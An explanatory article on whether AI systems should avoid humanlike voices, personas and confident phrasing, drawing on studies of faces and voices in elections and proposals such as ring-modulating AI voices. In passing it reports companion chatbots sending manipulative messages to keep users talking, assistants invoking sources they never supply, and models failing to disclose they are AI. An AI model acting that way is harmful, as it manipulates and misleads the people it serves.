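# Should AI systems avoid voices, personas and phrasing that make people trust them?

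## What presentational trust cues are

Presentational trust cues are features of how an AI system delivers an answer, rather than what the answer says, that affect how much people trust it. They include a face on the screen, a synthetic voice, a name, a friendly manner, confident wording and a tidy layout. Designers can add or remove most of these without changing how accurate the system is.

Suppose someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. One system prints, "Cooked rice keeps for ten days." Another, called Maya, says in a warm, unhurried voice, "Good question! Cooked rice will definitely keep for ten days." Both answers are wrong, since the usual food-safety advice allows a few days at most, but Maya's listener may well be more likely to eat the rice. If so, that is a reason to leave out the voice, the name and the "definitely". But the same cues could also make a listener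 more likely to act on a correct answer, and some people enjoy them. The problem is older than computers, since voters also judge candidates' competence from their faces and voices.

### The kinds of cue

A face or avatar is the most obvious humanlike cue. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), an experiment on trust in language models, reviews earlier studies in which people trusted a computer more when its face was more humanlike. In another of those studies, people found a robot more trustworthy when its eyes stayed one colour than when they turned green as it spoke and blue when it recognised someone. People preferred the steady eyes, which looked more human, even though the changing colours showed what the robot was doing.

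Voice is easy to isolate as a trust cue because a designer can change it without changing the words. In one experiment, 2,165 American adults read a system's answers, and some also heard a synthetic voice speak the same text. Those who heard the voice rated the information as more accurate. Tone of voice can matter too. Rabin, Elyoseph and colleagues cite evidence that people rate polite-sounding voice agents as more trustworthy when the words stay the same.

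A name is often part of a persona, which is the name, role and stable personality that a system presents. In one study from the same review, people trusted a simulated self-driving car called Iris, which spoke in a recorded human voice, more than a car with neither a name nor a voice. Because Iris had both, the study cannot show which of them mattered. The pronoun "I" is also a presentational trust cue, as in "Here's what I found" rather than "Here's what the system found".

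Manner covers warmth and conversational habits, such as asking a follow-up question. Warmth here means friendliness and empathy, which are separate from accuracy. Researchers sometimes call a chatty written style a "conversational human voice".

Confident phrasing is a trust cue in the wording itself. Linguists call words that signal how sure the speaker is epistemic markers, and they include strengtheners such as "definitely" and hedges such as "perhaps". *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a much-used review of how people come to depend on machines, describes software that gave advice either as "You should definitely do this" or as "Perhaps you should do this". Dominant users tended to like the assertive version, and submissive users the tentative one. A designer who followed that finding would fit the wording to the user's personality, regardless of whether the advice was good.

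Trust cues also include an answer's polish, meaning its length, layout and references to sources. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, give the example of an assistant that answers a question about a deadline with "According to the agency's official notice" but supplies no notice. They examined about 369,000 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations, in which a user had replied to a claim that could in principle be checked. In these exchanges, 31.9% of the answers invoked research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. The gap may be smaller on users' screens, since saved conversations do not always keep the links that the user saw.

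The last two kinds of cue are close to content. Unlike showing a face, saying "definitely" amounts to a claim about the odds of being right, and that claim can be false. A user can check a working link to the agency's notice, while the phrase "official notice" only gives the impression that one exists.

### Trust, reliance and what a cue is worth

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when that person is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does, such as following the agent's advice. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not guarantee it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, and a patient may trust a chatbot but still call the doctor because the stakes are high. So if a study finds that a voice raised people's trust ratings, that does not show that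 they acted differently.

Overreliance means following wrong answers, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole in it, despite having the expertise to catch it. Underreliance gets less attention, perhaps because ignoring a good answer causes no visible damage. Lee and See describe examples of both that predate chatbots. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills refused to use automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

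Whether more trust helps users depends on how often the system is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a user who cannot tell which answers are right follows half of them at random. That user follows 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones. If a pleasant voice raises the share of answers followed to 70%, regardless of whether they are right, the user follows 56 right answers and 14 wrong ones. The user then rejects 16 fewer right answers (underreliance) but follows four more wrong ones (overreliance). That is a good trade for film recommendations, but a bad one for drug doses if following a wrong dose does more than four times the harm of ignoring a right one. If the system were right only 20 times in 100, the same voice would lead the user to follow 16 more wrong answers and only four more right ones.

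Speaking about public life in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk at the Houses of Parliament, the philosopher Onora O'Neill said, "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." The aim, she argued, should be to place trust well and to refuse it well. Doing so with an AI system requires some understanding of its trustworthiness, which is whether it deserves to be trusted with the task at hand.

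Trustworthiness depends partly on the user. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical diagnostic system that is right 85% of the time. A novice who would do worse alone has good reason to trust it, while an expert might reasonably require 95%. Another hypothetical system in the paper, a skin-cancer detector, is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin. If a light-skinned user and a dark-skinned user both require 90% accuracy, the first should find it trustworthy and the second should not.

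People can't observe trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues. How well they do depends on cue validity, which is how well a cue separates reliable sources or answers from unreliable ones. (Schlicker and colleagues call this "cue relevance", and the survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) uses the term "ecological validity".) In Schlicker and colleagues' model, which draws on the psychology of how people judge one another's characters, the strength of the link between a cue and what the system can do is separate from the weight the user gives the cue. A published accuracy figure may have a strong link but get little weight because the user never opens the manual. Their example of the opposite case is humanlike design, which often raises trust even though a developer can make any system humanlike regardless of its abilities.

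A nervous human expert may reveal doubt by hesitating, but an AI product hesitates only if its makers design it to, and they have little incentive to do so. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of conference papers on the subject, considers it unlikely that providers would deliberately signal mediocre or poor trustworthiness.

Validity also has two levels. A cue might distinguish good systems from bad ones, or a single system's right answers from its wrong ones. Maya's voice is the same for every answer, so it cannot show which answers are right. Phrasing could, if the system used "definitely" for answers that were nearly always right and "I think" for less reliable ones. Calibration is the match between the confidence a system expresses and how often it is right. If a system attaches "90% sure" to a hundred answers, about ninety of them should be correct. Lee and See use the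 same word for the fit between a person's trust and a machine's capabilities, but from here on it refers to expressed confidence.

### Why people respond socially to computers

Most people who use a talking assistant know that it is a machine, yet its name or tone of voice can still affect them. The best-known explanation, called "Computers Are Social Actors", comes from *The Media Equation* (1996) by the communication researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass. Drawing on thirty-five studies, they argued that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even while believing that it makes no sense to do so. They attributed this to the human brain having evolved in a world where anything that behaved socially was a person. They distinguished the effect from anthropomorphism, which they considered a rare and mistaken belief that something nonhuman has human traits.

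The experiment people usually cite for it is about politeness. A computer taught each student some facts, tested them, and praised its own teaching. The students then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. Those who used the same machine rated it more kindly, much as people do when a colleague asks "How did I do?"

A second experiment comes closer to measuring trust, which is different from politeness. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) had 56 students rank twelve items by their usefulness for surviving in a desert, discuss them with a computer, and rank them again. A fixed rule generated the computer's ranking from each student's own, so everyone faced the same amount of disagreement, and the computer's comments were the same for everyone. Students who were told they would receive the same evaluation as the computer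 thought its information was better and moved their final rankings closer to its suggestions. Telling students that they and the computer both belonged to the "blue team" had no effect. So even in the theory's early years, only some social cues changed what people did.

Later work has weakened the theory further. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people; the original comparison had ten in each group. On a ten-point index, the original ratings averaged 5.6 when people answered on the same machine and 4.5 when they answered on another. In the repeat, both groups averaged 5.7. Heyselaar suspects that people respond socially to technology while it is new and then stop. That would count against the evolutionary explanation, since brains have not changed in thirty years. But the original groups were so small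 that the effect may never have been as large as it looked. Heyselaar adds that today's participants may assume all computers share data, and so have been polite on both machines. The test also used a silent desktop computer that never called itself "I", so it is weak evidence about a chatbot with a voice and a name.

Evidence from conversational systems is more mixed than negative. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, which closely repeated a 2019 study of chatty customer-service bots, found some of the same effects, though they were generally smaller. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) reports that people's politeness fades faster in conversations with AI than with other people, but that they still judge polite systems more trustworthy. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that the classic experiments mostly used single sessions with machines that followed fixed rules and remembered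 nothing, whereas current chatbots adapt to the user. Social responses to machines therefore seem real but inconsistent, so each cue needs its own test.

### Two neighbouring questions

Whether a system must disclose that it is an AI is a separate question from how it should sound, because a plain text bot can pose as a human clerk and Maya can say in a warm voice that she is software. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) found that the AI's advantage appeared only when people were told it was human. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports an experiment in which people revealed more about themselves to a chatbot when they believed it was human. Honest labelling would remove that effect, but it would not change the voice or the "definitely". If Reeves and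 Nass are even partly right, people still respond to Maya's voice and phrasing when they know she is a machine.

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is a matter of content. Ibrahim and colleagues list it as a separate cause of overreliance, alongside humanlike language and expressions of certainty. If a user is convinced that rice keeps for ten days and the system agrees in order to please them, the answer is wrong, and a flat monotone would not correct it. A system with a warm manner can still tell the user to throw the rice away. Phrases such as "Good question!" are praise but don't change the answer, so they count here as manner.

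### Three positions

There are three views on how developers should handle these cues. The first is that they should remove or weaken whatever raises trust, much as Apple told designers to avoid personal pronouns in its guidance for its assistant Siri. The second, which Liao and Sundar (2022) develop in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, is that they should use cues that reflect how reliable the system really is and play down those that do not. The third is that humanlike cues are worth keeping for their benefits. Reeves and Nass gave an early version of this view when they argued that people need no instruction to use a machine that follows social rules, and enjoy it more.

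## What faces and voices do to votes

All three positions assume that a face or a voice can change what people do. Elections are a well-studied test of this assumption because voters see and hear candidates whose ability they cannot easily check, then cast votes that are counted.

### Judging competence from a photograph

Todorov and colleagues (2005), in *Inferences of Competence from Faces Predict Election Outcomes*, showed participants black-and-white head shots of the winner and runner-up in US Senate and House races and asked which person was more competent. If a participant recognised either face, the researchers discarded that participant's judgment of the pair. The candidate who looked more competent won 71.6% of the 95 Senate races and 66.8% of the 600 House races, compared with about 50% expected by chance. For the 2004 elections, the researchers collected the judgments before polling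 day, so participants could not have known the results. The more competent-looking candidate won 68.8% of that year's Senate races.

Candidates whom more participants judged the more competent-looking also tended to finish further ahead, with a correlation of 0.44 in Senate races (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Seven races differed greatly from this pattern. In six of them, the incumbent won despite looking less competent. The seventh was Barack Obama's 2004 victory in Illinois, where he had been the favourite long before the vote.

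People form these impressions quickly. In a separate test, 40 participants saw each pair for one second, and their judgments still predicted the winner in 67.6% of Senate races. *Elected in 100 milliseconds* (Olivola and Todorov, 2010), a review of this research, describes a later experiment with candidates for governor, in which participants predicted winners almost as well after a tenth of a second as with unlimited time. Their predictions got worse when the experimenters asked them to deliberate and make good judgments.

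All these percentages describe groups' combined answers. A single participant picks the winner only about 56% of the time, according to Olivola and Todorov. Averaging many people's answers cancels out individual tastes and leaves their shared impression, which correlates with votes.

Even young children seem to judge leaders by their faces. Antonakis and Dalgas showed people in Switzerland the faces of 57 pairs of opponents from an old French parliamentary election. Scientific American's *The body politic* describes how adults picked the face that looked more competent, while children aged 5 to 13 played a computer game about Odysseus' voyage home from Troy and chose a captain for their ship. The children's choices predicted the winners as well as the adults' did. Olivola and Todorov take this as evidence that people do not learn from experience which faces belong to competent people, since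 a five-year-old has had little experience to learn from.

At first the effect looked specific to competence. When participants rated the 2002 Senate candidates on seven traits, their ratings of competence, intelligence and leadership were correlated with one another, and the average of the three had a correlation of 0.58 with the margin of victory. Ratings of honesty and trustworthiness had no detectable link to the margin, and neither did ratings of charisma and likability. In a further analysis, competence ratings still predicted the margin after Todorov and colleagues controlled for how old, attractive and familiar the candidates looked.

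In later work summarised by Olivola and Todorov, Hall and colleagues found that looking honest or dependable did predict election results, and that the more important people considered a trait in a politician, the better it predicted those results. Olivola and Todorov conclude that voters want the right qualities but that some mistakenly look for them in candidates' faces. In some recent studies, attractiveness matters more than apparent competence. The evidence therefore links votes more securely to a favourable first impression than to looking competent in particular.

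### Lowering a voice

Gregory and Gallagher analysed recordings of US presidential debates from 1960 to 2000 and found that candidates with lower voices won a larger share of the popular vote. This is weak evidence that pitch affects votes, because there were few elections and the candidates differed in many other ways. An experimenter can remove those other differences by changing only the pitch of a recording.

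For *Sounds like a winner* (2012), Casey Klofstad, Rindy Anderson and Susan Peters recorded men and women saying, "I urge you to vote for me this November." They made a higher and a lower version of each recording and asked listeners which version they would vote for. Male and female listeners both preferred the lower one.

Klofstad, Anderson and Nowicki (2015), in *Perceptions of Competence, Strength, and Age Influence Voters*, repeated the test with 803 adults from across the United States. Each listener heard five pairs of men's voices or five pairs of women's voices. Each pair was a higher and a lower version of the same voice, about as far apart in pitch as middle C on a piano and the A below it. For each pair, listeners said which speaker was stronger, more competent and older, and which they would vote for. They voted for the lower version of a man's voice about 60% of the time. They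 favored the lower version of a woman's voice more often, with male listeners choosing it 67% of the time and female listeners 76%.

Listeners judged the lower version of a voice older about 80% of the time, but their judgments of age had less than half as much influence on their votes as their judgments of strength or competence. This suggests that sounding older, and therefore wiser, was not the main reason lower voices won votes.

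These listeners had to choose one version by voice alone, so the percentages exaggerate the effect pitch would have in a real campaign. There is some evidence that pitch still matters in real elections. Klofstad found that candidates with lower voices won a larger share of the vote in the 2012 House elections when they faced male opponents, after he allowed for campaign spending, the district's politics and incumbency. *Preference for Leaders with Masculine Voices Holds in the Case of Feminine Leadership Roles* (Anderson and Klofstad, 2012) reports mock elections for two positions that women typically hold. Men again preferred lower voices in both sexes, but women showed no preference between higher and lower male voices.

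### Do the cues signal ability?

Klofstad and Anderson (2018), in *Voice pitch predicts electability, but does not signal leadership ability*, tested in two ways whether deep-voiced politicians make better leaders, which would justify voters' preference for them. They first compared the voice pitch of members of the 2005–2006 US Congress with a published ranking of each member's power, and found no relationship. Klofstad explains in *Voice Pitch Influences Voters, But Do We Pick Better Leaders As A Consequence?* (Science Trends) that the ranking combined expert opinion with seniority, committee posts, leadership positions and influence on legislation.

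In the second test, an experiment on persuasion, participants heard statements such as "You should support stronger gun control laws" in voices of different pitch. The sample was 344 men and 433 women, according to a university press release, *Voice Pitch Sways Voters, Doesn't Result in Better Leaders* (Galoustian, 2018). Lower voices were no more persuasive than higher ones.

The result for Congress is weakened by the fact that every member had already won an election. If voters favour low voices, a politician with a high voice needs other strengths to get elected, and those strengths could hide a small real advantage of low voices. Similarly, short players who reach the top professional basketball league are exceptionally skilled, so height may be a poor guide to who scores most there, even though it helps in basketball generally. Another weakness is that a power ranking measures influence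 inside Congress, and a powerful legislator may still govern badly.

Klofstad concludes that the preference for low voices is neither good nor bad for democracy, because it does not change the quality of the leaders voters choose. That is true for a voter who would otherwise choose at random. But voice has no connection to ability, so a voter who lets it outweigh useful knowledge about the candidates makes a worse choice.

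Todorov and colleagues found no good evidence in 2005 that people can judge traits accurately from faces. In one study they cite, judgments of intelligence from faces had correlations below 0.18 with IQ scores. In another, baby-faced people tended to be more intelligent than mature-faced people, although others judge them less competent. In *Looking the Part*, Lenz and Lawson (2011) describe the research on accuracy as mixed and note that nobody had tested whether politicians with appealing faces do the job better. The evidence against judging politicians by their faces therefore comes from studies of people in general, and is less direct than the evidence on pitch.

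### Which voters respond

Most voters know more about a candidate than a photograph shows, and the extra information weakens the effect of looks. In one of Todorov and colleagues' studies, participants said whom they would vote for after seeing only the photographs. Their choices had a correlation of 0.83 with other participants' judgments of competence, compared with 0.56 for the real results of the same Senate races.

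Looks should therefore matter most to people who have seen the candidates but know little about them. Lenz and Lawson looked for this pattern in a survey of about 36,500 Americans before the 2006 elections for governor and senator. The survey tested people's political knowledge and asked about half of them how much television they watched. A group of 64 students had judged which candidate in each race looked more competent. Lenz and Lawson then calculated how much a candidate's support rose when 10% more of the students chose that candidate. The table gives the results in percentage points, as reported in MIT News' *Face value*.

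| Political knowledge | Little or no television | Average viewing | Most television |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest quarter | 0.8 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| Middle half | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Candidates' looks affected the votes of the least informed people six times as much if they watched the most television as if they watched little or none. Television made only a small difference among better-informed people. A ten-point gap in ratings of candidates' looks is ordinary. Lawson told MIT News that, among poorly informed voters, looking good helps a candidate about as much as already holding the office.

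One would expect this pattern if uninformed voters use a candidate's face as a shortcut. It also held when Lenz and Lawson controlled for campaign spending, incumbency, the candidates' experience and education, and early forecasts of how close each race would be. But Herrmann and Shikano (2020), in *Do campaign posters trigger voting based on looks?*, point out that good-looking politicians get more coverage, and in some studies more favourable coverage. Uninformed people who watch a lot of television might therefore learn more about the good-looking candidate's views and vote on those. In that case the bias would come from journalists, and voters would be responding reasonably to lopsided information.

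The link between looks and votes appears in many countries, including Brazil, Finland, Australia and Mexico, though the evidence is thinner for elections in Asia. Lin, Adolphs and Alvarez knew of only four studies comparing Asian elections with Western ones when they wrote *Cultural effects on the association between election outcomes and face-based trait inferences* (2017). They found problems with the studies' methods, and the results were inconsistent.

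### Do faces win votes?

A candidate's looks can be correlated with winning without causing it. Suppose a party has a good chance of taking a seat. Many strong candidates seek the nomination, and the party nominates someone who looks suited to office. That candidate then wins because the seat was winnable. If this happens often enough, winners will look more suited to office than losers even if no voter cares about faces.

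Atkinson, Enos and Hill (2009), in *Candidate Faces and Election Outcomes*, found signs of such selection. They measured how competent 972 congressional candidates looked, and found that the party out of office tended to run more competent-looking candidates in more competitive races. A small effect remained after they allowed for competitiveness and voters' party loyalties. For candidates challenging a sitting senator, looking more competent added about 4 percentage points among independent voters and 1 to 3 points among party supporters. The challenger's face did not change the outcome of any of the 99 Senate elections they studied. These are the original figures; Atkinson and colleagues published a correction in 2010. The political science site Good Authority took the paper as evidence that looks matter less than the hype suggests.

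The candidate with the better face wins about 70% of Senate races, but faces decide almost none of them, because most races are not close enough for a few points to change the winner. Part of the 70% also comes from selection, since candidates with better faces tend to run where their party already has a chance. The share of races that faces predict is therefore a poor measure of how much they sway voters.

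The strongest evidence that looks sway some voters comes from a randomised experiment, which rules out selection by parties. Shortly before real elections, Ahler, Citrin and colleagues (*Face Value?*, 2017) randomly gave people ballots with or without photographs of the candidates. The photographs increased the vote for candidates with more appealing faces. In general elections, they affected people who knew little about politics but not those who knew a lot. In primaries, where candidates of the same party compete, they affected even knowledgeable voters and strong partisans. A likely reason is that primary voters cannot use party labels, the most useful shortcut in a general election, to choose between candidates.

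This experiment shows how a photograph can affect people's choices when they see it as they choose. Many real ballots have no photographs, so a candidate's face can affect the vote only if voters have seen it elsewhere and remember it. Where ballots do have photographs and voters know little else about the candidates, appearance can be very strongly linked to winning. Lenz and Lawson cite one contest for urban development boards in which the best-looking candidates had close to a 90% chance of winning and the least appealing about 10%.

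Studies since 2020 mostly confirm a link between attractiveness and votes, but it can be small. PsyPost's *Study suggests that attractive candidates for the U.S. House of Representatives are more likely to win votes* (2020) reports one such study, by Sebastian Jäckle and colleagues. Herrmann and Shikano had American raters judge about 1,000 candidates from Germany's 2009 federal election. The most attractive candidates gained 1.2 percentage points over the least attractive, well below earlier German estimates, and looking competent had no conclusive effect. Attractiveness was related to votes only among people who remembered seeing the candidate on a poster. We would expect this if faces influence voters directly, although some of the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

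Candidates' faces therefore do seem to win them some votes, usually a few percentage points or less. The effect is larger when voters can see the candidates but have little else to base their choice on.

### From candidates to AI systems

Candidates have limited control over these cues. They can choose their hair, clothes and pose, and Cheung and Jintcharadze (2023) designed the experiments in *Effects of masculinity vs. femininity on competence judgement* partly because photographs mix these choices with the face itself. But candidates can't easily change the shape of their face, and Klofstad and colleagues describe voice pitch as a matter of anatomy and physiology. A party that wants a deeper voice mostly has to find another candidate, while a company that wants one for its assistant can generate several, test them on users and keep the one people trust most.

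Klofstad's experiments already resemble such a test, since they involve making two versions of a voice and counting which one people choose. In *Voice-based assessments of trustworthiness, competence, and warmth in blind and sighted adults*, listeners found women's voices more competent and trustworthy at a lower pitch, and warmer at a higher one. A company might therefore give a tax assistant a low voice to sound competent and a companion a higher one to sound warm. These experiments used recordings of people, however, so we are inferring that listeners would respond the same way to a voice they know is synthetic. We are also inferring that repeated testing would produce a voice that influences people more than any candidate's.

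A synthetic voice also carries less information than a human one. The pitch of a person's voice reliably indicates age and is somewhat related to physical strength, though neither trait makes someone a good senator. An AI system has no age or muscles, so its voice has zero cue validity unless designers deliberately tie the voice to the system's accuracy.

The findings about uninformed voters may also apply to people who use AI systems. They often ask a question because they do not know the answer, much like a voter who has seen a candidate's face but knows little about the candidate. The comparison is plausible, but no election study tests it. The effect could also be weaker for AI systems, because a voter chooses once every few years and rarely learns how the other candidate would have done, while someone who uses an assistant every day may catch its mistakes and stop being impressed by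 its voice.

The largest gap in the analogy is that voting for someone is more like choosing which assistant to use than like accepting a particular answer. In Klofstad and Anderson's persuasion experiment, lower-pitched voices did not make people more likely to agree with what they heard, even though similar voices win mock elections. The election research therefore suggests that a well-chosen voice could help a company attract users. Finding out whether it also makes those users believe wrong answers would take experiments with AI systems.

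## The case for making AI sound and look like a machine

Making every AI voice sound like a machine is one way to stop companies from picking whichever voice people trust most. Some researchers also want written answers to sound like a machine's, with no personal name, no "I" and no mention of feelings.

### The argument for suppression

Supporters of suppression would argue that a listener cannot tell from Maya's voice whether her advice about rice is right. The company that chose the voice earns more when people trust Maya, whether or not they should, and that single choice affects millions of people. Warning them does little good, because people respond to the voice even when they know Maya is software. Supporters would therefore conclude that the only dependable protection is to remove the voice.

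Everything in that argument except the conclusion is an empirical claim, and some of the claims have better support than others.

A pleasant voice is probably no guide to accuracy, especially now that lifelike voices are cheap. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, note that ElevenLabs offers instant voice cloning for as little as $5 a month. If such voices were expensive, having one might show that a company had money to spend on its product. The claim is weaker for words such as "definitely", because a developer could make a system use them only when its answer is likely to be accurate.

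There is also good evidence that companies benefit when users trust chatbots more than they should. Hindi (2025), in *Robert: Humanlike chatbots are good for business, but risky for users*, quotes the researcher Lionel Robert, who calls users' dependence "problematic" but "good for business". Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe an audit that found companion chatbots sending manipulative messages designed to keep users talking when they tried to say goodbye. One app, Flourish, sent no such messages, so the other companies could have left them out. Still, a company's aims do not always conflict with its users'. A firm that sells tax advice will lose customers if the advice keeps costing them money.

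ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together had billions of monthly users by late 2025, according to *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026). This scale makes the choice of voice more important, but it doesn't show that a warm voice is harmful, since such a voice might also help millions of people accept correct advice.

The argument depends most on the claim that humanlike cues affect people even when they know they are dealing with a machine. Otherwise, labeling the system as AI would be enough. Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, cite a study in which middle-school students called ChatGPT "supportive" and "understanding" while acknowledging that it was artificial. Freire and colleagues describe students who, after week-long programming workshops about Amazon's assistant Alexa, considered it more intelligent, felt closer to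 it and did not find it significantly less humanlike. But these studies measured feelings and impressions, so they do not show that people who know a voice is synthetic accept wrong answers because of it.

The conclusion that AI should sound and look like a machine is a value judgment. Someone could accept all the empirical claims and still keep a humanlike voice because people enjoy it or find the system easier to use. Supporters of suppressing humanlike cues care more about preventing misplaced trust, and they think anyone who wants to include such a cue should have to justify it.

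### The ring modulator

The security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan make the most specific proposal for voices in *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025). They argue that people need to know whether they are talking to a person or to a machine that serves someone else's agenda.

People often can't tell an AI voice from a real one. Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 people and tested them on about 600 listeners. Listeners who heard a real voice and its clone judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time. Other listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They recognised 61% of the AI voices, when guessing would have given 50%. AI voices have since improved, and *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes the best of them as indistinguishable from real speech.

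Schneier and Raghavan think labels are not enough, because AI speech turns up in so many forms. They want a mark that listeners can recognise in any language, even in a one-second clip. They propose using a ring modulator, which multiplies a sound by a steady wave. Sound engineers used ring modulators in the 1960s to create the voices of the Daleks, the robotic villains of *Doctor Who*, so many people already associate the effect with robots.

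Companies that provide AI voices would add the effect at a standard frequency between 30 and 80 Hz (cycles per second), with a depth of at least 20%. Schneier and Raghavan demonstrated it on an AI-generated podcast at 30 Hz, with depths of 25% and 40%, using a 50-line program that the AI model Claude wrote. They expect companies to test different settings and agree on a good balance.

If x(t) is the original sound at time t, f is the modulator's frequency and d is its depth, one simple way to write the result is:

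y(t) = x(t)[(1 − d) + d cos(2πft)]

When d is 0, the voice does not change. When d is 0.2, the part in square brackets moves between 1 and 0.6, so the voice becomes louder and quieter f times a second. At 30 Hz, the changes are too fast for people to follow individually, so they hear a rough buzz.

The effect also adds new frequencies. Suppose the original sound is a pure tone of 200 Hz, close to the pitch of many women's voices, so that x(t) = cos(2π·200t). Multiplying two cosines produces one cosine at the difference of their frequencies and another at the sum, each at half strength. With f = 30, the result is:

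y(t) = (1 − d) cos(2π·200t) + (d/2) cos(2π·170t) + (d/2) cos(2π·230t)

The tone has gained components at 170 and 230 Hz. When d is 0.2, the original tone keeps 80% of its amplitude, and each new one has 10%. A real voice also has overtones at 400 Hz, 600 Hz and so on, which each gain a similar pair. Human vocal cords mostly produce frequencies that are whole-number multiples of the voice's pitch, so the added tones make the voice sound mechanical. The effect doesn't depend on the words, so it works in any language.

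### Would people put up with it?

But people tend to dislike sounds that vary in loudness at these speeds. Arnal and Gonçalves explain in *Rough is salient* (2025) that variation between 30 and 150 Hz gives screams, sirens and fire alarms their harshness. In one experiment with rapid clicks, listeners' aversion peaked at 40 Hz, within the range Schneier and Raghavan suggest.

One reader of Schneier's blog called the sample voices grating, and another, whose hearing was slightly impaired, could barely understand the stronger version. Others thought the effect sounded like a bad phone connection, which would defeat the purpose of marking the voice as artificial. Schneier and Raghavan state that the modulator leaves speech intelligible, but they describe no tests with listeners. A modulation depth of 20% may be tolerable, since sounds become more unpleasant as the modulation gets stronger. Companies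 would need to check this on long calls and with people who have hearing loss. They could also offer those people an unmodulated voice after a spoken notice that it belongs to a machine.

One reader suggested making AI voices duller instead. That would be more pleasant to hear, but some people speak in a monotone too. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners judged eight AI clips and eight human ones in phone-scam scenarios. They tended to label monotone speech as artificial whether it came from a person or an AI, and most mistook five of the eight human speakers for AI. A flat voice might also be a poor signal for older people. *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function* links their greater difficulty in recognising AI speech to trouble processing prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech, rather than to poor hearing.

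### Scammers will not comply

Schneier and Raghavan accept that criminals will ignore the rule, but they reply that this is true of every security standard and that most AI speech will come from major companies' services.

Some criminals use those services too. In January 2024, thousands of Democratic voters received a call in which a fake Joe Biden told them not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. Barrington and colleagues report that the man who made the recording earned $150 and used ElevenLabs. If ElevenLabs had applied a ring modulator to all the speech it generated, the fake Biden's voice would have had an audible buzz.

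However, he could have removed the buzz. As long as d is below 0.5, the part of the formula in square brackets never reaches zero, so anyone who works out the settings can divide by it and recover the original voice. A watermark, a hidden signal that software can detect, may be harder to erase. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) describes one that its developers trained to survive compression, added noise and filtering. But a person answering the phone cannot hear a watermark, so it would complement the modulator rather than replace it.

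A more serious worry is that people will start to treat a natural voice as proof of a human caller. Suppose that 100 natural-sounding calls include 60 from people, 30 from honest companies' AI systems and 10 from scammers' AI systems. If the honest companies add the modulator, 70 natural-sounding calls remain. The share from people rises from 60% to 86%, but the share from scammers also rises, from 10% to 14%. The number of scam calls has not changed, so the rule does harm only if people become less careful. Schneier and Raghavan expect people to learn that a call from a relative asking for money may come from a voice clone, but they would have to learn this from something other than the modulator.

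### Machine-like text

For written answers, the equivalent proposals change the wording instead of the sound. An essay published by Bangor University asks companies to remove "I" and all references to emotion, judgment and thought. The author already tells chatbots to refer to themselves as "AI" in the third person, and to speak in a flat tone in voice chats. Bhat and Long would replace names such as "Claude" with "Language Model Assistant" and regularly remind users that the system has no feelings. They would allow some warmth, but want to stop people from mistaking it for real care.

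Another reason to avoid "I" is that it hides who made a decision. In an example from a New York Times article by Kashmir Hill, quoted by FlowingData, ChatGPT refused a request in 2023 with the words "My apologies, but I won't be able to help you with that request." The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a version stating that OpenAI had designed GPT-4 not to respond to such requests, which lets users know which company to complain to.

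*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more detailed code. It forbids fake hesitations, claims to have a body or hobbies, expressions of emotion, and "we" when it implies that the system is human, but it allows "I". These are defaults, so an adult who understands what the system is can still ask it to play a character.

Huang and colleagues then tested 26 models on messages chosen because they tend to provoke violations. Grok-3 broke the code in 67.3% of checks, while Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, did so in 13.8%. Developers can therefore remove much of this behaviour. They have made less progress in getting systems to disclose that they are AI when a user seems to think otherwise. Even Grok-4.7 failed 53.1% of those checks.

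There is less evidence that every item on these lists matters. Freire and colleagues report that replacing "the system" with "I" did not make people see a system as more humanlike overall, and had small, inconsistent effects on how accurate it seemed. A strict ban on "I" could do harm, because "I think" and "I'm not sure" are common ways to express doubt. A developer who removed them would need to replace them with something like "This answer is uncertain", or the system would sound more confident than before.

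### Making developers justify humanlike features

An essay on Philosophy News proposes that AI systems have only the humanlike qualities they need to do their job, and that developers justify anything more. This baseline is less strict than Schneier and Raghavan's, since the essay's author accepts that ChatGPT should not be "robotically off-putting".

Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024), in *All Too Human?*, reach a similar view from inside Google DeepMind. They want developers to assess whether a humanlike feature's benefits justify the likelihood and severity of harm before adding it. The features they list range from saying "I" to telling a user "I feel lonely when you're not around". They accept trust that matches a system's abilities, but are wary of trust that comes from feeling close to it.

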